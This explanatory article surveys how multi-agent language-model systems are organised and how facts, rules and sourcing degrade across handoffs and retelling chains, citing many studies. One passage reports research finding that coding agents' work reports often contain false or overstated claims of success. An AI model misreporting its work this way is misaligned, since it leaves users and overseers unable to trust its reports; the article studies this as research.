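# How multi-agent language model systems are organised, and how information degrades as it passes between agents

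## How can several language-model agents be organised?

In a multi-agent language model system, several agents, each running on a large language model, work on a task together or act in a shared setting. Developers use these systems to write software, search the web, analyse data and simulate groups of people. The agents exchange text, and none has direct access to what another has read. Their arrangement therefore determines which facts reach each agent and in whose words.

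### Models, agents and messages

A large language model is a neural network, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and produces more text. To use it, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program. The program assembles the text the model will read, called its context, and acts on what the model writes. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the context normally combines standing instructions, a record of the current circumstances and the task itself. The model's context window limits how long the context can be. The model can draw only on its context and what it absorbed in training.

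A tool is a function that the surrounding program can run on the model's behalf, such as a web search, a database query or a command that edits a file. The model writes a call with the necessary parameters. The program, which holds the code and the passwords, runs the function and puts the result into the context for the next step. An agent is a language model in a loop of this kind: it reads its context, calls a tool or writes a message, and continues from the result. (Weber's own definition is looser and takes in any component that turns a prompt into a response, with or without tools.)

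Messages between agents are also text. One agent writes a message, the program copies it into another agent's context, and the second agent reads it along with everything else there.

Suppose that on a Wednesday, a company asks language-model agents to update its web shop to store a second delivery address for each customer. The change affects the website, the customer database and the invoicing code. While searching the company's files, one agent finds a note from the accounts department saying that nobody may change the billing table before Friday, because the month's invoices are still going out. The rule is now in that agent's context. Another agent that is about to change the billing table will have the rule only if somebody wrote it down, the program delivered it, and it is still in that agent's context when it makes the edit.

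### The parts of an agent system

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system by four components:

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the communication topology (who can send messages to whom), and Ω is the orchestration policy (the rules for directing the work and combining its results). A multi-agent system has more than one agent. In the web shop, E is the company's code and database. C determines whether the agent that read the accounts note can write to the agent editing the invoicing code, and Ω determines whether anyone has to approve that edit.

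Each agent has a reasoning policy (normally the language model), a set of tool calls open to it, a memory, and a decision function that picks the next action from the history so far. The history begins with the task description. At each step *t*, agent *i* takes an action α, the environment returns an observation *o*, and the program appends both:

h(i, t+1) = h(i, t) ⊕ (α(i, t), o(i, t))

Here ⊕ means "append". When the history outgrows the context window, the program truncates it. The index *i* matters for the billing rule because each agent has its own history, and the accounts note enters only the history of the agent that opened it.

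The topology C can be sparse or dense. Five agents have four links if one acts as a centre and the others talk only to it, and ten if they can all talk to one another. Where there is a central agent, Ω also fixes how that agent combines the others' outputs, whether it may override them, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops.

Kim and colleagues separate communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the direction of the agents' activities. Telling an agent that accounts wants the billing table left alone until Friday is communication, while telling it to do the website first and the billing table on Friday is coordination. The two are easy to tell apart in a system with a central agent, where dividing the task and watching progress are separate from reporting findings. In a leaderless group, the same discussion has to serve both purposes. A group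 can tell every member about the Friday rule and still have nobody who delays the edit to the billing table. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* that working together requires managing the work as well as exchanging information.

### The first frameworks

Computer scientists were specifying how separate processes coordinate long before language models existed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) traces the idea to work such as the actor model of 1973 and the Linda system of 1985, in which programs left data in a common store without naming a recipient. Some of the assumptions behind that work don't hold for language models, because the same input can produce different outputs and a message in ordinary language has no guaranteed form and no guarantee of how the recipient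 will interpret it.

Most of the well-known frameworks for language-model agents date from 2023. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had two chat agents cooperate by playing roles. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) describes the procedure step by step. A person first gives each agent a role suited to the task. One agent then acts as the user and gives instructions, and the other acts as the assistant and carries them out, until they reach a solution.

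*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents in a simulated small town with no task to finish. Each agent had a written log of its experiences, from which the program retrieved entries by relevance, recency and importance. The researchers gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, and word of it spread through the agents' own conversations over two simulated days.

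Two other groups modelled their systems on software companies. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides work into design, coding and testing, in that order. For each subtask, an instructor agent and an assistant agent talk until they agree on a solution. The next phase receives that solution without the conversation behind it, partly because the models of the time could not hold the full record in their context windows. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) arranges its agents in an assembly line of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality tester. The agents write structured documents and diagrams instead of chatting. They publish these to a common message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs.

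*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lets the developer program which agents talk to each other and when the conversation ends. Each agent can draw on a model, a tool or a human. One ready-made option is a group chat in which a manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts each reply to the other agents.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, observes that the field's early papers called all of these structures "multi-agent collaboration" and treated them as interchangeable. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, introduced a distinction between workflows and agents that many developers now use. In a workflow, code written beforehand fixes the path that models and tools follow, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools as it goes. Willison, in a blog post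 with the same title, welcomed the clarity, since most people who talk about agents seem to assume that everyone else shares their definition.

### Five structures

The distinction between workflows and agents concerns who chooses the next step. It does not specify how several agents are arranged, and names for these arrangements vary. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses a common grouping by shape: a chain, a star around a central controller, and a mesh. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list seven things that a coordination structure must specify, including the permitted message flows, the rule for combining outputs, the stopping condition, the handling of failures, and authority. They point out that two systems with identical links can still differ in who makes the final decision.

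The table compares five structures by what matters most to the fate of a fact like the billing rule.

| Structure | Who reads what | Who checks | Who can correct | Who ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in stages | The agent reads its own full history, up to the context limit | The same agent, using tests and other tools | The same agent, at any later step | The agent, or a step limit in the program |
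| Fixed workflow | Each stage reads what the design passes to it | Review stages or automatic checks, where the designer put them | A later stage, or an earlier one if the design loops back | The program, after the last stage |
| Orchestrator with workers | Workers read their assignments; the orchestrator reads their reports | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, by overriding a result or reassigning the part | The orchestrator |
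| Peer team | Each peer reads the messages and shared records that reach it | Any peer, though none has to | Any peer can object; the group decides | Agreement, or a limit on rounds |
| Agent community | Each agent reads whatever it opens in the shared record | Whoever takes an interest | Anyone the platform allows to reply or edit | Usually nobody |

**One agent working through stages.** A single agent plans the update, edits the code and tests it in one loop. Kim and colleagues count this as one agent even if the model criticises its own drafts, because a single sequence of steps controls everything. The agent stops when it judges the task complete, and Anthropic recommends also setting a limit, such as a maximum number of iterations. If the agent opens the accounts note while planning, the note is still in its context, word for word, when it reaches the billing table, provided the history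 fits. On a long job, the program may cut the oldest part of the history or replace it with a summary, and the agent then relies on a shortened account of what it read earlier.

In a **fixed workflow**, a person or program lays out the steps before the task arrives. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a workflow as a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool runs or whole agents and whose edges can be fixed, conditional or circular. In the simplest version, prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and the designer can add automatic checks between steps. Some workflows run several calls in parallel and combine the answers, for example by vote.

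For the web shop, the stages might be analysis, design, coding and testing. The analysis stage finds the note. The design stage sees the rule only if the analysis mentions it, and the coding stage sees it only if the design repeats it. A template with a space for deadlines and restrictions would help. If the template had space only for a list of files to change, the rule would probably be lost at the first step. Tran and colleagues describe a chain in which every stage also receives the original human request. That would not preserve the billing rule, which was in the company's files and not in the request. The testing stage might not catch the omission either, since code that works on Wednesday passes its tests even if accounts wanted the change to wait.

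**Orchestrator with workers.** A central agent splits the task, writes an assignment for each worker and combines their results. According to Anthropic, this differs from a workflow with parallel branches because the orchestrator works out the subtasks from each request, rather than having them defined in advance. *InconLens* (2026) adds that the orchestrator monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Weber distinguishes several related designs. A router only recognises the type of request and forwards it to the right specialist, while a planner revises its plan as feedback arrives. Larger systems put further planners between the top and the workers. In 2025, central control was the usual choice among the published case studies that Weber examined from one framework platform.

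Here the billing rule has to pass through two messages to reach the worker that handles invoicing. The worker studying the database reads the note and mentions the rule in its report to the orchestrator, which then has to include it in the invoicing worker's assignment. The other workers never see the rule and don't need to. If the database and invoicing workers started at the same time, the invoicing worker may have changed the table before the orchestrator received the report.

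**Peer team.** The agents share a task and message one another directly, with none in charge. Weber mentions shared blackboards, voting and auctions as ways for them to divide the work among themselves. The arrangements Meiklejohn describes include debates and shared notebooks, which give agents different things to read. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own, usually over a few rounds. With a shared notebook, agents add what they have learned to a common log and consult it before proposing anything.

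In a debate, the billing rule reaches the team if the agent that found it includes it in its argument. In a shared notebook, every peer that reads the entry before acting sees the rule. With private messages, the agent that found the rule can send it directly to the peer writing the invoicing code, which takes one message instead of the two needed with an orchestrator. But it may also message the wrong peer or nobody, and no agent is assigned to check for this.

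**Agent community.** A large or open group of agents meets through a forum, a code repository or another shared record, often with no task in common. The town of Park and colleagues was an early small example, though its agents passed news in conversation. Suppose the web shop's code is a public project to which hundreds of agents, run by different owners, propose changes. The finder posts the billing rule on the project's discussion board, but an agent that arrives on Thursday and goes directly to the code doesn't see it. Someone may reply that accounts has moved the date to Monday. A later reader may come across either post first, and the work has no natural end at which someone would compare them.

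### Mixed systems

Few real systems fit neatly into one row of the table, and Weber found nested and hybrid designs to be common. One assistant for choosing manufacturing equipment is a router with specialists, one of which is itself a fixed workflow of several model calls. The coding agents of four major providers combine the first structure with the third, since a main agent works through its own loop and hands parts of the job to subagents. Developers can also add a guardrail agent to any structure, which only checks what the other agents do and blocks it if necessary. Tran and colleagues note that some systems create or change the links between agents during a job.

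Even the early frameworks can be classified in more than one way. *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration* (2026) describes ChatDev and MetaGPT as systems with handcrafted links and a fixed order of interaction, whereas Tran and colleagues discuss them under decentralised structures. Both descriptions are defensible, because the designers fixed the order of the stages but no central agent runs either system. For tracing a piece of information, the particular link it has to cross matters more than the system's label.

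The agent teams in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code mix central and peer control in another way. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that delegates to teammates, which work in parallel and also coordinate with one another. In such a team, the agent that finds the accounts note could directly warn the teammate working on invoicing, which would then leave the billing table alone. If neither told the lead, the lead might see an unfinished item on Thursday and give it to a third teammate that had not been told the rule.

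## What is lost when one agent reports to another?

In a handoff, one agent continues from what another has written instead of from the original material. The sender may have read hundreds of files and test results, but the receiver gets a few paragraphs and must rely on them unless it goes back to the source. Information degradation is any loss or change between what a source established and what a later agent acts on.

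### Four kinds of loss

Suppose the web-shop agent that found the accounts note (no changes to the billing table before Friday) reports to the agent that will edit the invoicing code. The report can fail in four ways.

| Kind of loss | Wording of the report | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is omitted | "The change affects the website, the customer database and the invoicing code." | Edits the table on Wednesday |
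| A fact is changed | "Nobody may change the billing table after Friday." | Hurries to edit the table before the weekend |
| A rule loses its force | "Accounts would like us to wait until Friday, but this shouldn't hold up the release." | Notes the date and edits the table anyway |
| A claim loses its source | "The billing table is frozen until Friday." | Waits, but if another message gives Monday, doesn't know which to believe or whom to ask |

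Every useful report omits things. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Both figures were much the same whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so the amount a report omits is a poor guide to whether the work will need correcting.

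Omitting a detail does harm when the receiver needs it. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models build agents for business tasks. The benchmark's own software splits each build between an orchestrator and a coding agent that sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost. One banking agent expected a field called "message", but the test system sent "messages", so the agent failed before serving any customers. The strongest models did not lose the names.

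A sender may also leave something out because it hasn't worked it out yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents play small text-based worlds with hidden rules, then leave a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. The worlds' designers could fit all the rules into that space. When the next player received the complete record of earlier play instead of a note, it did as well as an agent that had played throughout, so the loss came from writing notes rather than from changing agents. Most of the loss arose because each note built on the one before, but some remained even when the writer could consult the full record.

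An agent's report can misstate the work it describes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents took back after a user challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task.

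In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine for creating tables, but that routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment. An agent that continued the work from this report would have had no reason to inspect the routine.

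A rule can lose its force in a handoff even when the text still mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send out a document before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the document.

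Their main experiment had 1,296 episodes, and the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle in every one. One model call then wrote the handoff, and another chose an action without seeing the underlying policy. When the handoff carried the obstacle over directly, the rule always kept its force. When the writer left the unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with, the rule was weakened or lost in 76.7% of handoffs, and the receiver chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. In a simulated series of summaries, the rule was weakened or lost more often (97.2%), but the receiver chose fewer forbidden actions (31.9%).

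Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and restored four details: that the action must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the receiver to check its authorisation instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the handoff just as misleading for any other reader.

The percentages don't show how often agents weaken rules in ordinary work. The experimenters set up conditions that pressured agents to weaken the rule, and told the receiver to trust the handoff and not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle. The tasks were also synthetic, with a short list of possible actions.

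A summary can lose the information that a claim comes from a weak source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 cases about invented subjects in which several web pages repeat a claim that goes back to one weak source. In one case, every page dates the founding of Veramoor to 1204, and the claim comes from an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. When asked about the sources, GPT-4o identified them as weak or circular in 97 of the 100 cases. When it had to answer from its own summary of the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 cases. Attaching its own verdict on the sources to the summary reduced this to 3.

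Several models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, almost never made the mistake when given the pages themselves, but the summary test covered only four older OpenAI models. The attached verdict also has to be right, because when the researchers supplied wrong ones, the answering models followed them in 159 of 164 cases.

A summary that keeps a claim correct but drops who made it and how sure they were will still pass common tests of factual accuracy, according to *FACTWASH* (2026). The next agent may then judge the claim by how confident it sounds. In an experiment in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an agent used a stored remark about a person's clearance to decide whether to grant access. When the remark sounded confident, the agent granted access 81% of the time, whether the remark had no source, came from a user or cited a forged "system of record". It never granted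 access when the remark was worded as "a user thinks".

A handoff can also lose very little. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models briefs containing twelve facts and asked them to pass everything on. After a strong model rewrote a brief once, a reader could still recover at least about 97% of the facts in each of five formats. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters preserved 96% in prose when told to keep every name and number, but 80% when it had to fit the facts into JSON, a structured data format. These models only had to pass on every fact, whereas an agent reporting on its own work must also decide which parts of a long history the receiver will need.

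### Measuring the loss

Whether an omission matters depends on what the receiver has to decide. Information theory can express this exactly. Let H be the sender's full history, M its message, and Y the right answer to the receiver's question. For the agent editing the invoicing code, the question might be whether it is allowed to change the billing table today.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the answer Y. If each possible answer y has probability p(y), the entropy is the average of −log p(y), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. An agent that considers yes and no equally likely has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats, while one that knows the answer has an entropy of zero.

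Mutual information, written I(Y; M), is the average amount by which reading M reduces the entropy of Y. If yes and no are equally likely at first, Y has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Reading a history that includes the accounts note removes all of that uncertainty, while reading a message that only lists the affected files removes none, so the message's mutual information with Y is zero.

The sender writes M from H. It may add some randomness, as language models usually do, but that randomness has no connection with Y. The data processing inequality then holds:

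I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H)

Rewriting can't add information about the answer, because anyone who had H could have written M too. (H has to include whatever relevant knowledge the sender's model acquired in training. Otherwise a knowledgeable sender could tell the receiver something that wasn't in H.)

To put a price on the missing information, suppose the receiver must state a probability for each answer. If it gave probability q to the answer that proves right, it pays a penalty of −log q. This rule is called logarithmic loss, and it punishes confident mistakes most heavily. The best policy is to state the true probabilities given what one has read. The average penalty then equals the entropy that remains, which we can write as Ent(Y | M) for a reader of the message and Ent(Y | H) for a reader of the full history. The cost of receiving M instead of H is the difference:

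loss = Ent(Y | M) − Ent(Y | H)

Because the sender made M from H, a reader who already has H learns nothing further about Y from M. So Ent(Y | H) equals Ent(Y | H, M), and substituting gives:

loss = Ent(Y | M) − Ent(Y | H, M) = I(Y; H | M)

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove this result in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, as part of a general theory of handoffs. The expression on the right is conditional mutual information, which measures how much more someone who has read the message could learn about the answer from the history. In the billing example, it is log 2 when the message is the list of files and zero when the message states the rule.

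The formula doesn't include the length of the message. A coding report that omits ten of eleven actions loses nothing if none of them bears on the receiver's question, but omitting one relevant sentence can lose everything the receiver needs. The same report may also be sufficient for one receiver and useless to another. A list of changed files is enough for an agent reviewing those files, but the agent working on invoicing needs the rule.

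The formula assumes an ideal reader who knows how the sender writes and can interpret every message correctly. By this measure, a sender that always reversed the truth would lose no information, because the ideal reader would undo the reversal, but a real agent would be misled. Changed facts and weakened rules can therefore do more harm than I(Y; H | M) indicates.

### The ideal central decision maker

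Ao and colleagues extend the argument from one message to a whole system. In their model, agents receive outside signals, such as the user's request, a document or a tool's output, as well as messages from earlier agents. The last agent chooses an action. Ao and colleagues prove that the system's expected loss can't be lower than that of an ideal central decision maker with all the same outside signals. This is because the final action depends only on those signals and on randomness unrelated to the answer, so the central decision maker could match the system by reproducing the entire exchange itself.

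The theorem has several conditions:

- The central decision maker must have every signal that any of the agents has. If workers open files that the central agent never sees, they bring in new outside signals, and the theorem doesn't rank the two systems.
- Messages can't go round in a loop. This excludes less than it seems to, since a conversation with a fixed number of turns can be drawn as a longer chain.
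- The signals depend on a fixed state of the task. The model leaves out actions that change the environment and so affect what the agents observe next.
- The central decision maker draws the best possible conclusion from everything it has, however much there is to read. Real models have limited context windows and make mistakes, so whether one real agent comes close to the ideal is a matter for experiment.

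The theorem also implies that a reviewer can improve on the best decision a message allows by running a test, which produces a new signal, but not by rereading the message. In practice, a second reading may still catch a mistake, since neither the author nor the reviewer is ideal.

Ao and colleagues also measured the effect of a single handoff. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions was 90.7% when it read them directly. Accuracy fell to 41.2% when one agent passed a prose message to a second, which chose the answer without seeing the question. Few designers would withhold the question on purpose, so the result is evidence of how much accuracy a bad handoff can lose, but not of how much a typical one does.

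Agents preserved more information when they passed on a probability for each of the four options instead of prose. In a three-stage version with 50 of the questions, they got 75.2% right with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. The first agent had read the whole question, so its probabilities, if correct, contained everything its evidence implied about the answer. This no longer holds when two agents each have part of the evidence.

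### When each agent has part of the evidence

Suppose one agent knows whether a customer ordered a type A or type B connector, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be A or B. The task is to determine whether the delivery matches the order.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show that two correct reports can together give the receiver no information. In their example, one agent knows that the customer ordered A, but not whether the warehouse delivered A or B. Both are equally likely, so the agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. It would have reported the same if the order had been for B. The other agent, which knows only what was delivered, also reports 50% in either case. The receiver still has log 2 nats of uncertainty about whether the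 delivery matches the order. If the agents instead report "A" and "B", the receiver knows that the delivery is wrong.

Let H be the two agents' combined evidence and M their pair of reports. Reporting probabilities loses I(Y; H | M) = log 2 nats of information about Y, while reporting the connector types loses none. Better estimates wouldn't reduce this loss, since both agents' probabilities were already exactly right.

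Probabilities are enough if each agent's evidence bears on the answer independently. Chu and Shen's example is a machine that may be faulty, with three agents each reading a different sensor. Given the machine's true state, an error in one sensor makes an error in another no more likely. All three agents also see the result of a shared inspection. To combine n such reports, one converts each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), adds them and corrects for the shared evidence:

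joint log-odds = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared evidence alone

Without the subtraction, the inspection would count three times. Using this formula, Chu and Shen recovered the correct joint probability from the two main models' reports in all 32 combinations of readings.

The researchers set out three requirements for successful communication. The message must contain enough for the joint decision (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant evidence (selection), and the receiver must use it correctly (utilisation). To tell which requirement had failed, they built artificial tasks whose exact answers they could calculate. Their main models were Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and they used a small Gemma model as a check. These are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The tightest message limit was 64 tokens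 (the word fragments that models read and write), far less than agents normally exchange. The log 2 result is mathematical and applies to any model, but the scores below might not carry over to larger models or less tidy tasks.

**Sufficiency.** The full version of the connector task adds requirements for capacity and operating temperature. On 60 test cases, the best way of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers. When a program forwarded the underlying specifications to a reader model, all three models got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their 16 errors came from sending probabilities instead of the specifications.

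In another task, Chu and Shen tested nine settings that differed in how much information probability reports would lose in theory. The measured penalty for the 27B model was always within 0.020 nats of the prediction. The 9B model deviated more because it made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

**Selection.** One agent has an error code, and another has a manual that lists, for each of 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needs service. If the agent with the manual doesn't know the code, its message has to cover every code that might come up, which in the worst case takes a number of bits proportional to the number of entries. If the agent with the code sends it first, 6 bits are enough to identify one of 64 entries, and the reply takes one more.

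With 64 tokens available, sending as much of the manual as would fit produced 74 correct answers out of 100, while sending the question first produced 100. When both agents knew the code from the start, the two methods did equally well, so the difference came from not knowing what to send. Models that chose the entries themselves got 66 and 69 correct, slightly below the fixed rule's 74, because they sent fewer entries than would fit.

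Asking first has drawbacks. It required three model calls instead of one and, for the 27B model, more than twice as many tokens, including reasoning. Gemma left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 right, compared with 37 when it received part of the manual. The benefit also disappeared when Chu and Shen encoded the manual compactly enough to fit all of it into the message. In the web shop, where the history is too long to encode this way, the invoicing agent could ask the others whether they know of any restriction on the billing table. The agent that found the accounts note would then not have to guess who might need it.

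**Utilisation.** A complete message can still be too hard to use. Chu and Shen enlarged the manual to 1,024 entries and compressed it to fit within 256 tokens. The 27B model received the whole table and the question. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when they reran the same prompts with up to 32,768. Three errors are a small sample, but the messages in those cases were complete, and the model needed more reasoning tokens to decode them.

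## What happens when a message is retold many times?

In a transmission chain, the first agent reads the original, and every later agent reads only what its predecessor wrote. The children's game of telephone is one example, and psychologists have used such chains since the 1930s to study how people remember and pass on stories. The data processing inequality applies at every link, so retelling can't add information about the original. The inequality doesn't determine how fast information is lost or whether the loss ever stops.

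### Two models of decay

The simplest model assumes that every fact has the same probability f of surviving each retelling, and that a lost fact never returns. After n retellings, the expected share of facts still in the text is:

share surviving = fⁿ

If each agent passes on 95% of the facts it reads (f = 0.95), its work would look good in a test of a single handoff. But only about 60% of the facts survive ten retellings, 36% survive twenty, and fewer than 1% survive a hundred. If f is 0.99, 37% survive a hundred.

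The other model assumes that each retelling pulls the text towards a form the language model favours, such as a certain length or tone, and that the text then stays there. Researchers call this resting place an attractor. Let x be the length of a text, and suppose a round of retelling changes it like this:

next x = I + s·x

If s lies between −1 and 1, x approaches I / (1 − s) whatever its starting value. With I = 400 characters and s = 0.2, this limit is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 600, then 520, then 504, while one of 100 characters grows to 420, then 484, then 497. The closer s is to zero, the faster x approaches its limit.

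If information decays steadily with each retelling, a long enough chain loses all of it. If the text instead drifts to an attractor, some of its content may survive indefinitely, but what survives depends on the model's preferences and may have little to do with what the receiver needs.

Access to the original stops the losses from compounding. Suppose each agent sees the original as well as its predecessor's text, and restores a missing fact with probability g. If p is the share of facts in one text, the expected share in the next is:

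next p = f·p + g·(1 − p)

The share of facts present settles at g / (1 − f + g). With f = 0.95 and g = 0.5, about 91% of the facts are present however long the chain becomes. Without the original, g is zero, so the final share is also zero. Re-grounding, which gives a later agent the original alongside the handoff, relies on g being above zero.

### Where retold texts settle

In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield passed texts along chains of language models and found that the models favoured some of the same kinds of content as people do. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues gave the first general account of how retold texts drift towards favoured forms, with a way to measure where the texts settle and how strongly they are drawn there.

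The researchers ran 50-step chains with six models, starting from 20 texts written by people. All the agents in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted the equation above to each property, counting each 50-step chain as one round.

For every combination of model, task and property, the fitted equation had a stable value, at which the property would stop changing. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero, and the pull towards its stable value was stronger than for the other three properties. The pull was also stronger in looser tasks, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. The stable value depended on the model. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The result after one step was often a poor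 predictor of the result after fifty. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B at first, but more toxic ones after nine steps.

These measurements don't count facts, and a text can settle into a pattern without losing its meaning. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The texts tended to alternate between two wordings, so each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier more than the one just before it. Switching between models or prompts didn't break the cycle. The models with the most regular cycles also tended to preserve the meaning best.

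*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) is the most direct test of how well facts survive retelling. They passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 steps, using a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash at each step, and repeated the whole chain 100 times. The article contained 26 trackable details. About nine were left after 20 steps, and 8.8 on average after 100. Steady decay with f = 0.95 predicts the number left after 20 steps well (9.3), but it predicts almost none after 100.

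Details differed greatly in how well they survived. The city's name survived in every chain, whereas half of the hedged statements were gone after a single step. If each kind of detail has its own f, the total levels off once the fragile ones have disappeared, so the plateau doesn't prove that the text reached an attractor. Either way, a single average survival rate would overestimate the chances of a phrase such as "likely to increase" and underestimate those of a place name.

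Ghafouri and Ferrara also retold ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Assertiveness, scored from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4 for every version, so tentative texts became more confident and overconfident ones less so. An agent at the end of such a chain could hardly tell from the wording how confident the original author had been.

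### Translation chains

Retelling can also replace facts with false ones. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a model translated an English text into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the retold version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

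Mohamed and colleagues used 150 short documents from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and news. They compared every English version with the original, using standard similarity scores for wording and meaning. To measure factual accuracy, they had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each version into small claims and check whether the original supported them. This second measure detects changed and invented facts but not omitted ones, so a text reduced to one true sentence would get a perfect score.

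On the news articles, the average rate of factual loss was four to five times as high through Thai as through French. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training.

Mixing more languages and models into a chain was expected to increase the loss, and the chain with more languages did lose more. When each round went through French and Thai, about 6.3% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, compared with 5.4% when it also went through Chinese and German. But the longer rounds had five translations instead of three, so the extra steps alone could explain the difference.

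Adding models had mixed effects. Alternating between Llama and Mistral was slightly worse than using either alone for French, while for Thai the result fell between the two. Adding a third model, Gemma, to the French and Thai loop slowed the loss a little, to 7.5% after ten rounds. In a smaller test of rephrasing English texts, the mixture with Gemma lost the most. The effect of adding a model seems to depend on how well it handles the task rather than on variety itself.

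Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both helped preserve the original text. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. When Llama translated between English and French at a temperature of 1.0, factual accuracy fell continuously. At a temperature close to zero, it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, as one would expect if the text had reached a form that survives the round trip unchanged. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail also preserved more than a plain request to translate.

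Mohamed and colleagues conclude that some distortion is unavoidable, but their models had only seven to nine billion parameters. Zeng found very little loss with a stronger model. After six retellings of a brief, a reader could still recover at least 97.3% of its facts in every format. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was between 61% and 82%.

The small model's results also show why one handoff can be a poor test of a format. When the model was told to keep every name and number, prose led JSON by 96% to 80% after one retelling, but only by 82% to 75% after six. From the second retelling on, f was therefore about 0.97 in prose and 0.99 in JSON.

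The chains preserved errors just as well. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through, the wrong name was still there three steps later in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief indicated the right name, so no later agent could have corrected it without seeing the source.

### Are agents faithful by nature?

*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) adapted a classic experiment on rumours. Fifteen agents, prompted to relay the information "as accurately as possible", passed a short story down a line, and software scored how similar each version was in meaning to the original.

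*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), first released in September 2025, challenges experiments of this kind. It argues that when language models are used to simulate human societies, many apparently spontaneous behaviours come from the experimenters' instructions. To test this, the researchers reran the rumour chain with the original instruction, with no such instruction, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible.

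Fidelity fell significantly faster in chains without the instruction to be accurate. These chains did not differ statistically significantly from the deliberately inaccurate ones, and the researchers describe the faster loss as a natural tendency that the instruction had hidden.

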